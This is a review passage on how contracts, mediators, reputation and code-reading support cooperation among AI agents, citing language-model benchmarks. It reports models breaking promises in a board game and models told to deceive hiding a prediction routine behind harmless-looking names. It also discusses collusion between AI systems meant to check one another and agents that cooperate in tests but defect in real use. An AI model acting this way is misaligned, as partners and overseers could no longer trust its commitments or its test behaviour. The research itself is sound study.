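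The payoff table shows why it holds. Without a contract, A and B both defect and get 1 each. Suppose A proposes that B pay it 1.9 if both cooperate, and that a lone defector pay its partner 10. Under this contract both agents will cooperate, giving A 4.9 and B 1.1. B accepts because 1.1 is more than 1. A has to leave B only slightly more than B would get without a contract and keeps the rest, so A does best by maximizing the total, which is 6 if both cooperate and at most 5 otherwise.

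The same reasoning gives the proposer nearly all the gains. B could threaten to reject anything less than an equal split, but carrying out the threat would leave B with 1 instead of 1.1, so the threat is not credible under the theorem's assumptions. A socially optimal outcome in this sense need not be fair.

*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen, Damani and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, extends the theory to agents that see only part of the state. A wider range of contracts still raises total reward in equilibrium, but it also gives the agents more to explore while they learn.

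Exploration is difficult because an agent can't evaluate a contract until it can predict how all the agents will behave under it. Early in training, agents can't predict this, so they may reject good contracts and never learn how to play under them. Haupt and colleagues therefore split training into two stages. The agents first practice under randomly chosen contracts that they can't refuse, with the contract's terms as an input to their policies. The researchers then freeze those policies and train the agents to propose, accept and reject contracts.

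The agents learned to earn total rewards at or near the maximum in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and a public goods game. Contracts also helped in simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. In the pollution game, for example, the other agents pay an agent for cleaning the river. The designers decided in advance what the payment was for, and the agents negotiated only the amount. These experiments show that agents can learn to set the size of a payment, but not that they can work out which actions a contract should reward.

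### Why one-sided payment offers can fail

The guarantee also depends on how the agents make and accept proposals. In 2005 Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed that agents do not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if both can commit to payments at the same time without the other's consent. Tewolde and colleagues cite this result as a reason for requiring acceptance.

An obvious attempt is for each agent to promise its partner 2 for cooperating. That makes up for the 2 a defector would gain against a cooperator, and the two payments cancel out if both cooperate. But A can do better by making a different offer. Getting B to cooperate with a *defector* costs only slightly more than 1, because B would otherwise get 1 from mutual defection. A can therefore promise B 1.1 for cooperating, and also promise to pay B 1.5 if A itself cooperates. The second promise looks generous, but its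 purpose is to make A's own defection credible:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2.4, 3.6 | 0.5, 4.5 |
| **A defects** | 3.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs include B's original promise to pay A 2 for cooperating. Defecting is now A's dominant action, and B's best reply is to cooperate, which gives B 1.1. A gets 3.9 instead of 3. B could gain in the same way, so the pair of simple promises is not an equilibrium.

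If A had needed B's signature, B could have refused. One-sided offers can still work when only one player needs an incentive. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which one player can earn 10 only if the other gives up a safe payoff of 1. If the first player offers the other 5 to do so, both end up with 5.

### Mediators that learn their rule

A designer can write the mediator's rule by hand for a two-by-two game, but not for a long game in which nobody knows the best policy in advance. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) trains the mediator alongside the agents. Each agent maximizes its own reward and decides whether to commit, which means letting the mediator act for it. The mediator learns a separate policy for every possible group of committed agents, and its reward is the sum of that group's rewards.

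Ivanov and colleagues found that agents often refused to commit to a mediator trained only to maximize this sum, either because its choices did not suit them or because they could gain by exploiting the agents that had committed.

A three-player public goods game shows how the second problem arises. Each player has 1 token, and every token contributed returns 0.8 to each player. If all three commit, the mediator contributes all their tokens and each player gets 2.4. If one leaves, the mediator still does best for the remaining two by contributing their tokens, because they get 1.6 each instead of 1. The player that left keeps its token and gets 2.6, which is more than the 2.4 it would get by committing. The mediator can prevent this by refusing to contribute for only two players, which would leave everyone with 1.

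Training has to reward the mediator for giving agents a reason to commit, even when this lowers the payoff of a smaller group. Ivanov and colleagues added the condition that an agent must expect at least as much from committing as from acting alone. Whenever an agent would do better alone, training increases the penalty for violating this condition, and the mediator adjusts its policies until the agent does at least as well by committing.

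They also varied how long commitments lasted. An agent that can leave after every step might accept help, then withdraw before its turn to give any. Longer commitments gave the mediator more power to raise the total reward.

Under this approach, each agent still pursues its own payoff. By contrast, training language models on the sum of everyone's payoffs made them easy to exploit in Trust-and-Split. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz had proved that in any symmetric game, some mediator can achieve the highest total payoff in an equilibrium where every agent commits to it. But a group of agents might still gain by leaving together, and Ivanov and colleagues did not train their mediator to prevent that.

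Punishing those who stay out can also lower the payoffs of those who delegate. In the example above, one player who refuses to delegate makes each of the other two lose 0.6. In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proposed a mediator that changes the delegating players' actions only in ways that leave none of them worse off. In the example, it would contribute for the two delegating players, who would get 1.6 each, but the third could keep free-riding. McAleer and colleagues report large gains in total payoff from this design. If the mediator is wrong about what the agents want, performance falls back towards what they would have achieved without it.

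### Comparing the mechanisms with language models

Tewolde and colleagues' benchmark, CoopEval, is the first to compare repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts using the same language models and games. The researchers tested six models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash without it separately. The other four were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The models made more than 50,000 decisions. In each prompt, the researchers told the model to maximize its own points and gave the actions neutral labels.

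The benchmark's four social dilemmas include a prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game described at the start. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. Each player wants to undercut the other slightly, so rational players end up at 2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does, but a partner who keeps the returns from a full investment gets 20.

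Under repetition and reputation, another round followed with probability 0.8, and the models saw the last three rounds. With reputation, they met a new partner each round. One version of reputation showed only the partner's past games, and the other also showed those of the partner's earlier partners.

For mediation, each model proposed a rule for what the mediator would do for each number of delegating players. The models then voted for as many proposals as they liked and played with the winning one. They chose contracts in the same way. Each contract set a payment to or from the other players for each action, and took effect only if everyone signed. On the usual payoff table, a contract under which each cooperator receives 3 from its partner has the same effect as making a lone defector pay 3, because the payments cancel when both cooperate.

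Tewolde and colleagues proved that mediation, contracts, repetition and reputation can all support cooperation. If an outcome is better for every player than some equilibrium of the original game, it can be an equilibrium under mediation or contracts. The same is true under repetition and the fuller form of reputation if the game is likely enough to continue. The simpler form of reputation supports such an outcome only in a weaker sense, because the threats that sustain it need not be credible. Each proof uses strategies similar to grim trigger. The theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria, such as one where all players reject every contract and defect, since one player's signature has no effect without the others.

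The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0 means everyone defected and 1 means everyone cooperated. The figures for single games are rescaled from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
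| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's games only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' games | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, with or without reasoning. Contracts did best overall, but nearly all of their lead over mediation came from the public goods game. In the other three games, contracts averaged 0.78 and mediation averaged 0.77.

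Mediation is harder with three players, because one refusal can keep a mediator from cooperating if it does so only when everyone delegates. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was the dominant action but then picked an action at random to "stay unpredictable". Some models also proposed poor mediators for this game, but 94 per cent of the contracts they proposed for it made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did.

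### Why selection raised cooperation

The last column estimates what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models earned the most. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models. Over 1,000 steps, they increased the shares of models with above-average payoffs and reduced the others.

Without a mechanism, this process removes cooperators. GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games, so other models exploited it and it disappeared from the population. The mechanisms give cooperators the advantage instead. Suppose some agents always delegate to the mediator in the payoff table above, and others always defect. Delegators get 3 from each other and 1 from defectors, while defectors get 1 from everyone, so delegators spread even if they start out rare.

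The same thing happened with the language models. Under mediation, GPT-4o scored 0.243 on average and Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning scored 0.868. As the less successful models became rarer, the others met more partners that delegated, signed or reciprocated, and cooperation became almost universal. A high score in the original mix did not guarantee survival. For example, with contracts in the public goods game, Qwen3-30B started with the second-highest payoff and finished with the second-lowest, presumably because it had profited from models that were disappearing.

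This is good evidence that selfish users could choose a cooperative model without giving up payoffs. It is weaker evidence about deliberate exploitation, because the process only changed the shares of six existing models, none of which had been trained to find weaknesses in the mechanisms. Tewolde and colleagues leave tests with agents trained to do so to future work.

### Why reputation did badly

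The models had enough information to reward good conduct, but they cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had just defected.

Many records were also bad from the start. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, the models other than Gemini free-rode or undercut their partners 50 to 100 per cent of the time. A few early defections can spread as each new partner reacts to them. The simpler form of reputation makes this worse because, like image scoring, it doesn't distinguish punishment from exploitation. The fuller form does distinguish them, but the models did even worse with it.

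The models may have had trouble reading the long nested histories. In the prisoner's dilemma, showing them fewer past rounds tended to increase cooperation, as it did in the experiments on the memory curse. A lower chance of another round also tended to increase cooperation, although it should make a selfish player cooperate less. Uncertainty about the partner's intentions appeared in 58 per cent of the models' explanations under reputation, and reciprocity appeared in none.

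In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, models that exchanged gossip cooperated far more. Their messages identified who had behaved badly, whereas Tewolde and colleagues' models had to infer this from lists of moves. The games and models also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the wording contributed. But it suggests that the poor scores of Tewolde and colleagues' models resulted from presenting reputations as lists of moves rather than from a limit on reputation in general.

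### Contracts that models negotiate in conversation

The contracts in CoopEval consist of one number per action. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) tests models on a more open-ended task, a board game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching color for each move. One starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green chips for the goal. A player scores nothing unless it reaches the goal, which earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip left, up to 70 if it takes a shortest route.

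In the main version, players can't swap chips directly. They can only promise to supply chips for a partner's later moves. The game doesn't enforce these promises, so a player can refuse when its partner tries to move. A player that needs no more help therefore has a reason to break its promise.

The researchers then let the players negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the game:

- A tile contract lists the squares that each player will pay for. A judge model turns the conversation into structured data, both players confirm it, and a program transfers the chips.
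- A points contract specifies how many of its 20 finishing points a player will give its partner, and a program makes the payment at the end.
- A plain-language contract is the conversation itself. Before each move, the judge reads it and decides whether the agreement covers that move.

On 20 of the 80 boards, each player could reach the goal alone, and on another 20, neither could. On the remaining 40, only the player with red chips could. Each model played against a copy of itself and was prompted to care only about its own score. The table shows how often the models broke their promises without a contract, and how often both players reached the goal.

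| Model | Promises broken, no contract | Both finish, no contract | Tile contract | Points contract | Plain-language contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 82% | 86% | 80% | 65% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 95% | 94% | 99% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 43% | 76% | 46% | 55% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 44% | 80% | 49% | 65% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 71% | 69% | 70% | 65% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94% | 26% | 68% | 28% | 29% |
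| Average | 32% | 60% | 79% | 62% | 57% |

Tile contracts raised the players' joint score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum, but they did not make the models more honest. With a contract in place, the models still broke 29 per cent of the promises it did not cover, and Qwen3-30B broke 94 per cent. The score rose because the players made 38 per cent fewer arrangements that relied on promises.

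In another version of the game, players could swap chips on the spot, so neither had to trust the other to hand over chips later. Tile contracts then helped much less, raising the joint score from 81 to 84 per cent. This is consistent with the contracts helping mainly by removing the need for that trust.

Wyse and colleagues also paired different models on the boards where neither player could finish alone. The table shows their average scores.

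| First player and second player | No contract | Tile contract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-30B | 0.0 and 8.0 | 54.0 and 47.2 |
| Qwen3-30B and GPT-4.1 | 51.5 and 3.2 | 65.2 and 48.5 |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.5 and 60.5 | 60.0 and 60.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 | 63.0 and 70.5 | 60.8 and 59.0 |

When Qwen3-30B went first, it let GPT-4.1 pay for its moves but kept only 6 of its 102 promises. A tile contract protected GPT-4.1 from these broken promises and raised Qwen3-30B's score too. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, and in those pairs a contract lowered both players' scores. A contract is therefore most useful with an unreliable partner, although an agent may not know in advance whether its partner is reliable.

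These results come from older models playing a small game. Only GPT-4.1 played each board more than once in the main experiment, but its five runs per board gave the same ranking of contracts as a single run.

### Gaps in a contract

A contract protects an agent only in the situations it covers. On the boards where neither player could finish alone, each needed two chips from the other, but the contracts covered only about 1.3 squares per player on average, so the players still had to arrange the rest during the game.

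Players made fewer further arrangements under plain-language contracts (0.7 per game) than under tile contracts (1.4), although both kinds covered about the same number of squares. Models that declined to trade cited the contract as a reason 94 per cent of the time when it was in plain language and 74 per cent when it was a tile contract. Both players finished in only 46 per cent of games with plain-language contracts, compared with 61 per cent with no contract. An incomplete contract can thus be worse than none if the agents treat it as complete.

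Gaps in a contract can also leave room for deliberate cheating. Suppose a contract makes a seller pay 3 for failing to deliver but doesn't mention quality. If the seller earns 5 by delivering worthless goods and 3 by delivering good ones, it has no reason to deliver good ones. Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem by assuming that contracts can refer to anything that affects the agents' rewards, but real contracts are limited to what somebody thought to include and an enforcer can observe.

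Points contracts are meant to avoid the problem by rewarding the final result. A player that will receive some of its partner's points has a reason to help in ways the contract doesn't list. On boards where one player controlled the last squares before the goal, that player refused to pay for its partner in 30 per cent of cases without a contract and in 21 per cent with a points contract. The improvement was modest, and points contracts hardly changed how often both players finished.

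### Enforcement and mistaken judgments

In all these experiments, the researchers' software enforced the contracts perfectly and at no cost. Outside a simulation, someone has to detect a breach and collect the payment. If a lone defector has to pay its partner 3 but escapes some of the time, it is better to cooperate with a cooperator only if

5 − 3e < 3, and so e > 2/3,

where e is the probability that the defector actually pays. A payment of 10 would lower the threshold to 1/5, but only if the defector has 10 to pay. An agent that can abandon its identity may leave nothing to collect, so the other side would need a deposit beforehand. CT-Bench sidesteps the issue by setting a player's score to 0 if it can't supply a chip that its tile contract requires.

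Payments also have to be possible, and Tewolde and colleagues point out that one player often can't transfer what it values to another. Mediators avoid this difficulty, but they require an agent to give up control of its action. If the agent could delegate and then defect anyway, the arrangement would be no more binding than a promise.

An enforcer can make mistakes in either direction. Suppose it wrongly penalizes an honest agent with probability m and wrongly excuses a defector with the same probability. If the penalty is f and the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 − fm and defecting is worth 5 − f(1 − m). Cooperation is better if

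f(1 − 2m) > 2.

With a penalty of 3, the error rate must be below 1/6. With an error rate of 1/4, the penalty must be above 4. No penalty works if the enforcer is wrong half the time.

The judge in CT-Bench appears to have done far better than this. Wyse and colleagues found only three mistakes among the 1,155 moves it approved under plain-language contracts, and each time it had confused two nearby squares. That figure doesn't show how often the judge refused a move that the contract did cover. The judge's job was also easy, since the agreements concerned colored squares on a small board. A dispute about whether a report was "thorough" would be much harder to decide, and the losing side would have a reason to mislead the judge.

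### Unequal bargains and confused signatories

Binding contracts hold agents to bad agreements as well as good ones. In contract theory, the proposer gets nearly all the gains, and the language models in CT-Bench showed a milder version of this. The player that opened the negotiations secured about 60 per cent of the points promised in points contracts, even on boards where neither player had an advantage.

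Differences in bargaining power had a larger effect. When one player needed help and the other didn't, 39 per cent of points contracts gave points to only one side (74 per cent for the Qwen models). In one negotiation between copies of GPT-4.1, the stronger player opened by demanding all 20 of its partner's finishing points and settled for 18, offering none in return. When GPT-4.1 could see how dependent its partner was, the stronger player secured a net 12.9 points on average, compared with 5.1 when neither player could see the other's position.

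Tile contracts divided the benefits more evenly and raised the weaker player's average score by 68 per cent on these boards. The stronger player did not gain significantly, so a selfish player in that position has little reason to sign. The models mostly failed to find agreements that would have benefited both sides. Both players did better than they could have done without interacting in only 6 per cent of these games with tile contracts, 10 per cent with points contracts, and none without a contract.

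An agent can also lose by signing terms it has misjudged. In CoopEval's public goods game, the models averaged 1.44 under contracts, close to the 1.5 from full cooperation. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have earned had everyone defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Claude's results varied widely between runs. Because the overall average was close to full cooperation, most of the difference probably came from payments between players rather than free-riding. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

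Weaker models had trouble with contracts even when there was no conflict to resolve. In a stag hunt, every other mechanism brought GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B close to the maximum payoff of 5, but with contracts they averaged 3.53, about the same as with no mechanism. The extra steps of proposing, voting and signing may have distracted them from a simple choice.

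## Agents that can read or recognise each other's programs

Contracts and mediators depend on an outside party to collect payments or act for the players. Agents that are computer programs can instead read each other's code. An agent's code can include the rule "I cooperate if and only if you do", which a partner can check before it moves.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's text as input, then cooperates or defects once. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player gains by submitting a different one.

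Tennenholtz's example program cooperates if the partner's program is identical to itself, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player that submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium in a single round, without payments or future rounds. In other games, the same device supports the range of outcomes that the folk theorem allows under repetition. As with repetition, mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

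This program is fragile. If one developer adds a space, or writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", the texts no longer match and both programs defect. Two developers working separately would have to agree on every character beforehand.

Looser checks are easy to fool. In an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld recalls that many programs in an early tournament searched the other program's code for particular words, and that the winner contained such words but defected.

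### Proving that the partner will cooperate

A player is affected by how its partner's program behaves, not by how the code is written. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) therefore studied FairBot, a program from unpublished work by Vladimir Slepnev. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no partner can exploit FairBot.

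Two FairBots seem to be stuck, since each needs a proof about a program that is itself waiting for a proof. Slepnev showed that Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, gets them out. If a proof system can show that a statement would be true *if it had a proof*, the theorem says that the system can prove the statement outright. The argument runs as follows:

1. Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
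2. If S had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so S would be true.
3. The proof system can establish step 2 from the text of the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove S. Both FairBots find a proof and cooperate.

The two FairBots can use different programming languages. The original argument put no limit on the length of proofs, but Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that it still holds if each program checks only proofs up to some large fixed length.

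The outcome depends crucially on the default action. Suppose a program defects if it can prove that its partner will defect, and otherwise cooperates. By the same argument as for FairBot, two such programs prove that both will defect, and so they do, even though their rule seems more generous than FairBot's.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, solved the open problem of what happens when this program meets FairBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns any proof into another of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. Since nothing can exploit FairBot, FairBot defects and the generous-looking program cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues checked the result with Lean, software that verifies proofs.

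FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 3 when defecting would have earned it 5. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that its partner would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and it defects against programs that always cooperate.

The search in all these programs is finite, but Duclaux and colleagues found it too slow to run, so they worked out what each program would do by reasoning instead.

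### Simulating the partner

A program could instead simulate its partner's program and copy the result, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. To prevent this, the program in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) cooperates with a small probability ε without running the simulation. Otherwise, it simulates its partner playing against it and copies the partner's action.

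When two of these programs meet, simulating one may start a simulation of the other, and so on. Each run has a probability ε of cooperating without starting another simulation. This ends the chain, and every earlier run then copies that cooperation. The chain takes 1/ε runs on average, or 20 if ε is 0.05. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, except that it copies the opponent's simulated move instead of its move in the previous round.

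A partner that always defects gets 5 when the program cooperates without looking and 1 when it simulates first:

5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

Always cooperating earns 3, which beats always defecting when ε is below 1/2. Occasional defection can do better than cooperating even at some lower values of ε, because the simulation may show the partner cooperating just before it defects for real. At ε = 0.4, a partner that defects one time in six averages about 3.02, slightly more than 3. With these payoffs, full cooperation is the best reply only if ε is at most 1/3. A developer would want a much smaller ε, though that makes the chains of simulation longer.

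Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* that the two repairs, the simulating program and FairBot, cooperate with each other, so developers don't have to agree on which one to use. PrudentBot also cooperates with both if it tolerates a partner that cooperates with a defector with probability ε. The exact-copy program cooperates with none of the three.

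Simulation is harder in larger groups. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out that with two partners to simulate, each run starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. For small ε that is nearly two, so the number of simulations grows exponentially. An improved design can reach all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem if the programs can draw on the same random numbers. Cooper and colleagues proved that simulation can't reach all of them without this shared randomness.

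### Language models that write and read programs

People wrote all the programs described so far, mostly to prove theorems about them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models wrote and read the programs.

In the first test, a model read the Python code of one of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The researchers also scrambled the names in the code so that a model could not just recognize "TitForTat". The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models reasoned before answering.

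| Model | Original code | Scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88 | 84 |
| Kimi K2 | 87 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85 | 84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84 | 79 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83 | 79 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 83 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83 | 83 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 82 | 69 |
| GPT-4o mini | 80 | 72 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80 | 74 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75 | 66 |

These models are all out of date, and current ones would probably do better. But the question is easy, and a high score doesn't show that a model can tell which partners would retaliate, because the answer is "yes" for both tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation.

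In the second test, Kimi K2 wrote the programs. Two agents played ten matches of either Coins or a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. Before each match, each agent saw its partner's previous program and wrote a new one that could read the partner's current code during play. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents only to maximize their score, others to do so cooperatively, and others to deceive where it helped.

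GPT-4o then classified the strategies. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defenses against exploitation and sometimes copied their partner's logic. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their partners most often, and only they used feints with any frequency. One deceptive agent planned to use harmless-looking names and a decoy function called "naive_greedy_move" to hide a routine that predicted its partner's next move in Coins. The program it submitted included the prediction routine but not the decoy.

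Deceptive programs appeared mainly under instructions to produce them, and they did not earn much more than their partners. In a simulation where successful types spread, plain score-maximizers took over in Coins. In the prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable.

Reading code may have contributed little to the cooperation. The programs inspected their partners' code most in the first match and much less afterwards, when they relied on the history of play. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler over time and ended up close to tit-for-tat, which needs repeated play but no access to code. Transparency also does not guarantee that training will find the cooperative equilibrium. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite a 2020 study by Adrian Hutter in which reinforcement learners that could see each other's policies failed to converge on cooperation.

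A smaller experiment addressed the fragility of relying on exact copies. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar code, then paired programs it had written independently. The programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves over 20 rounds. However, the prompt also suggested tit-for-tat as a fallback, so similarity may not explain all of the cooperation.

### Seeing only how alike two agents are

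Agents may be able to cooperate without reading each other's code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that receive only a number measuring how much their policies differ.

Suppose B cooperates with an agent exactly like itself, and defects more often the more the other agent differs from it. If A changes its policy to defect with a small probability x, B sees the difference and defects with probability kx. A gains about 2x from its own defections and loses about 3kx from B's, so defecting doesn't benefit A if k is at least 2/3. B doesn't need to know anything else about A's program.

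Duclaux and colleagues examined how much agents need to know about each other's programs to cooperate. They gave eight simple programs an imperfect signal of which program they were facing, and measured how much of the uncertainty it removed. Each program cooperated only if it was sufficiently confident that its partner was one it would cooperate with under full information. For one of the two families of signals they tried, with a required confidence of 80 per cent, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the signal removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty. At 48 per cent, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. When the required confidence was 50 per cent, removing 14 per cent of the uncertainty was enough. The exact figures depend on the eight programs, which the researchers chose by hand. They were concerned about collusion between AI systems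 meant to check one another, and a designer trying to prevent this would want to keep the information below the threshold.

### Language models told that they are similar

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave language models a similarity score from 0 to 100 per cent before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They asked each model ten times at each score.

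Six of the nine models always defected at a similarity score of 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent. These were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B, and they reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent, in 70 per cent of trials, but its cooperation fell back to zero as the score rose further. GPT-4o, by far the oldest model, chose roughly at random.

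The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff and seldom about the total. Some models treated the score as the probability b that the partner would make the same choice, and assumed that the partner would otherwise defect. With the payoffs used here, cooperating is then worth 3b and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating looks better whenever b is above 1/3.

Philosophers have long disputed whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory, because an agent's own cooperation is evidence that a similar partner will cooperate. Under causal decision theory it fails, because the agent's choice doesn't affect the partner's, and defecting gains 1 or 2 whatever the partner does. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason in the causal way.

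The dispute doesn't arise when players choose programs or policies that their partners then respond to. In that setting, a player that switches to a more selfish policy changes the signal, which causes its partner to defect. In Kundu and colleagues' experiment, the score was fixed before the model chose, so defecting had no such effect.

A more practical worry is that the source of the score made little difference to the models' behaviour. Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score was based on a particular test, such as moral dilemmas, personality questions or random coin tosses. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in response to scores based on coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B discounted such scores, but when the coin tosses matched perfectly, DeepSeek still cooperated in about 25 per cent of trials and Gemma in about 67 per cent.

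The models were also poor judges of similarity. When the similarity score was their actual rate of agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it was low and they achieved about 2 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation. When they read each other's answers and explanations on the same exam and judged the similarity themselves, they achieved 62 per cent, although they were no more alike. A selfish agent could presumably exploit this by writing explanations that sound like its partner's.

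### Opaque networks and swapped programs

The main objection to this approach is that modern agents are not short, readable programs. A language model's behavior depends on billions of weights, and nobody can tell from them whether the model will cooperate, let alone prove it.

Simulation avoids part of this problem, since running a network doesn't require understanding it. But the partner would have to hand over its model or let a trusted machine run it. The model must also be unable to tell the simulation from the real encounter. Otherwise it can cooperate in the simulation, then defect in the real encounter and receive a payoff of 5. Duclaux and colleagues similarly point out that testing a model from outside deters defection only if the model can't distinguish the tests from actual use.

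Another reply is to have the network write a program that makes the final decision. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, a language model wrote a short program that made the moves. A partner can inspect such code even if it can't inspect the model that wrote it. This suits decisions that can be coded in a few dozen lines, such as when to release a payment, but is much less useful for open-ended negotiation.

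Readable code doesn't help if the agent runs something else. Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that publishes the code it uses to allocate donations. Publishing the code is only a promise to use it, because the charity could still run different code. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can always substitute a program that acts differently but looks the same to its partner, the only stable outcomes in which players don't randomize are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

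Tennenholtz's players submit their programs to a shared computer, which runs exactly what they submitted, so no player can show a partner one program and run another. The players therefore depend on an outside party again, but its job is easier than enforcing a contract. It has to confirm that the program running is the one the partner read, but it never has to decide whether anyone broke an agreement.
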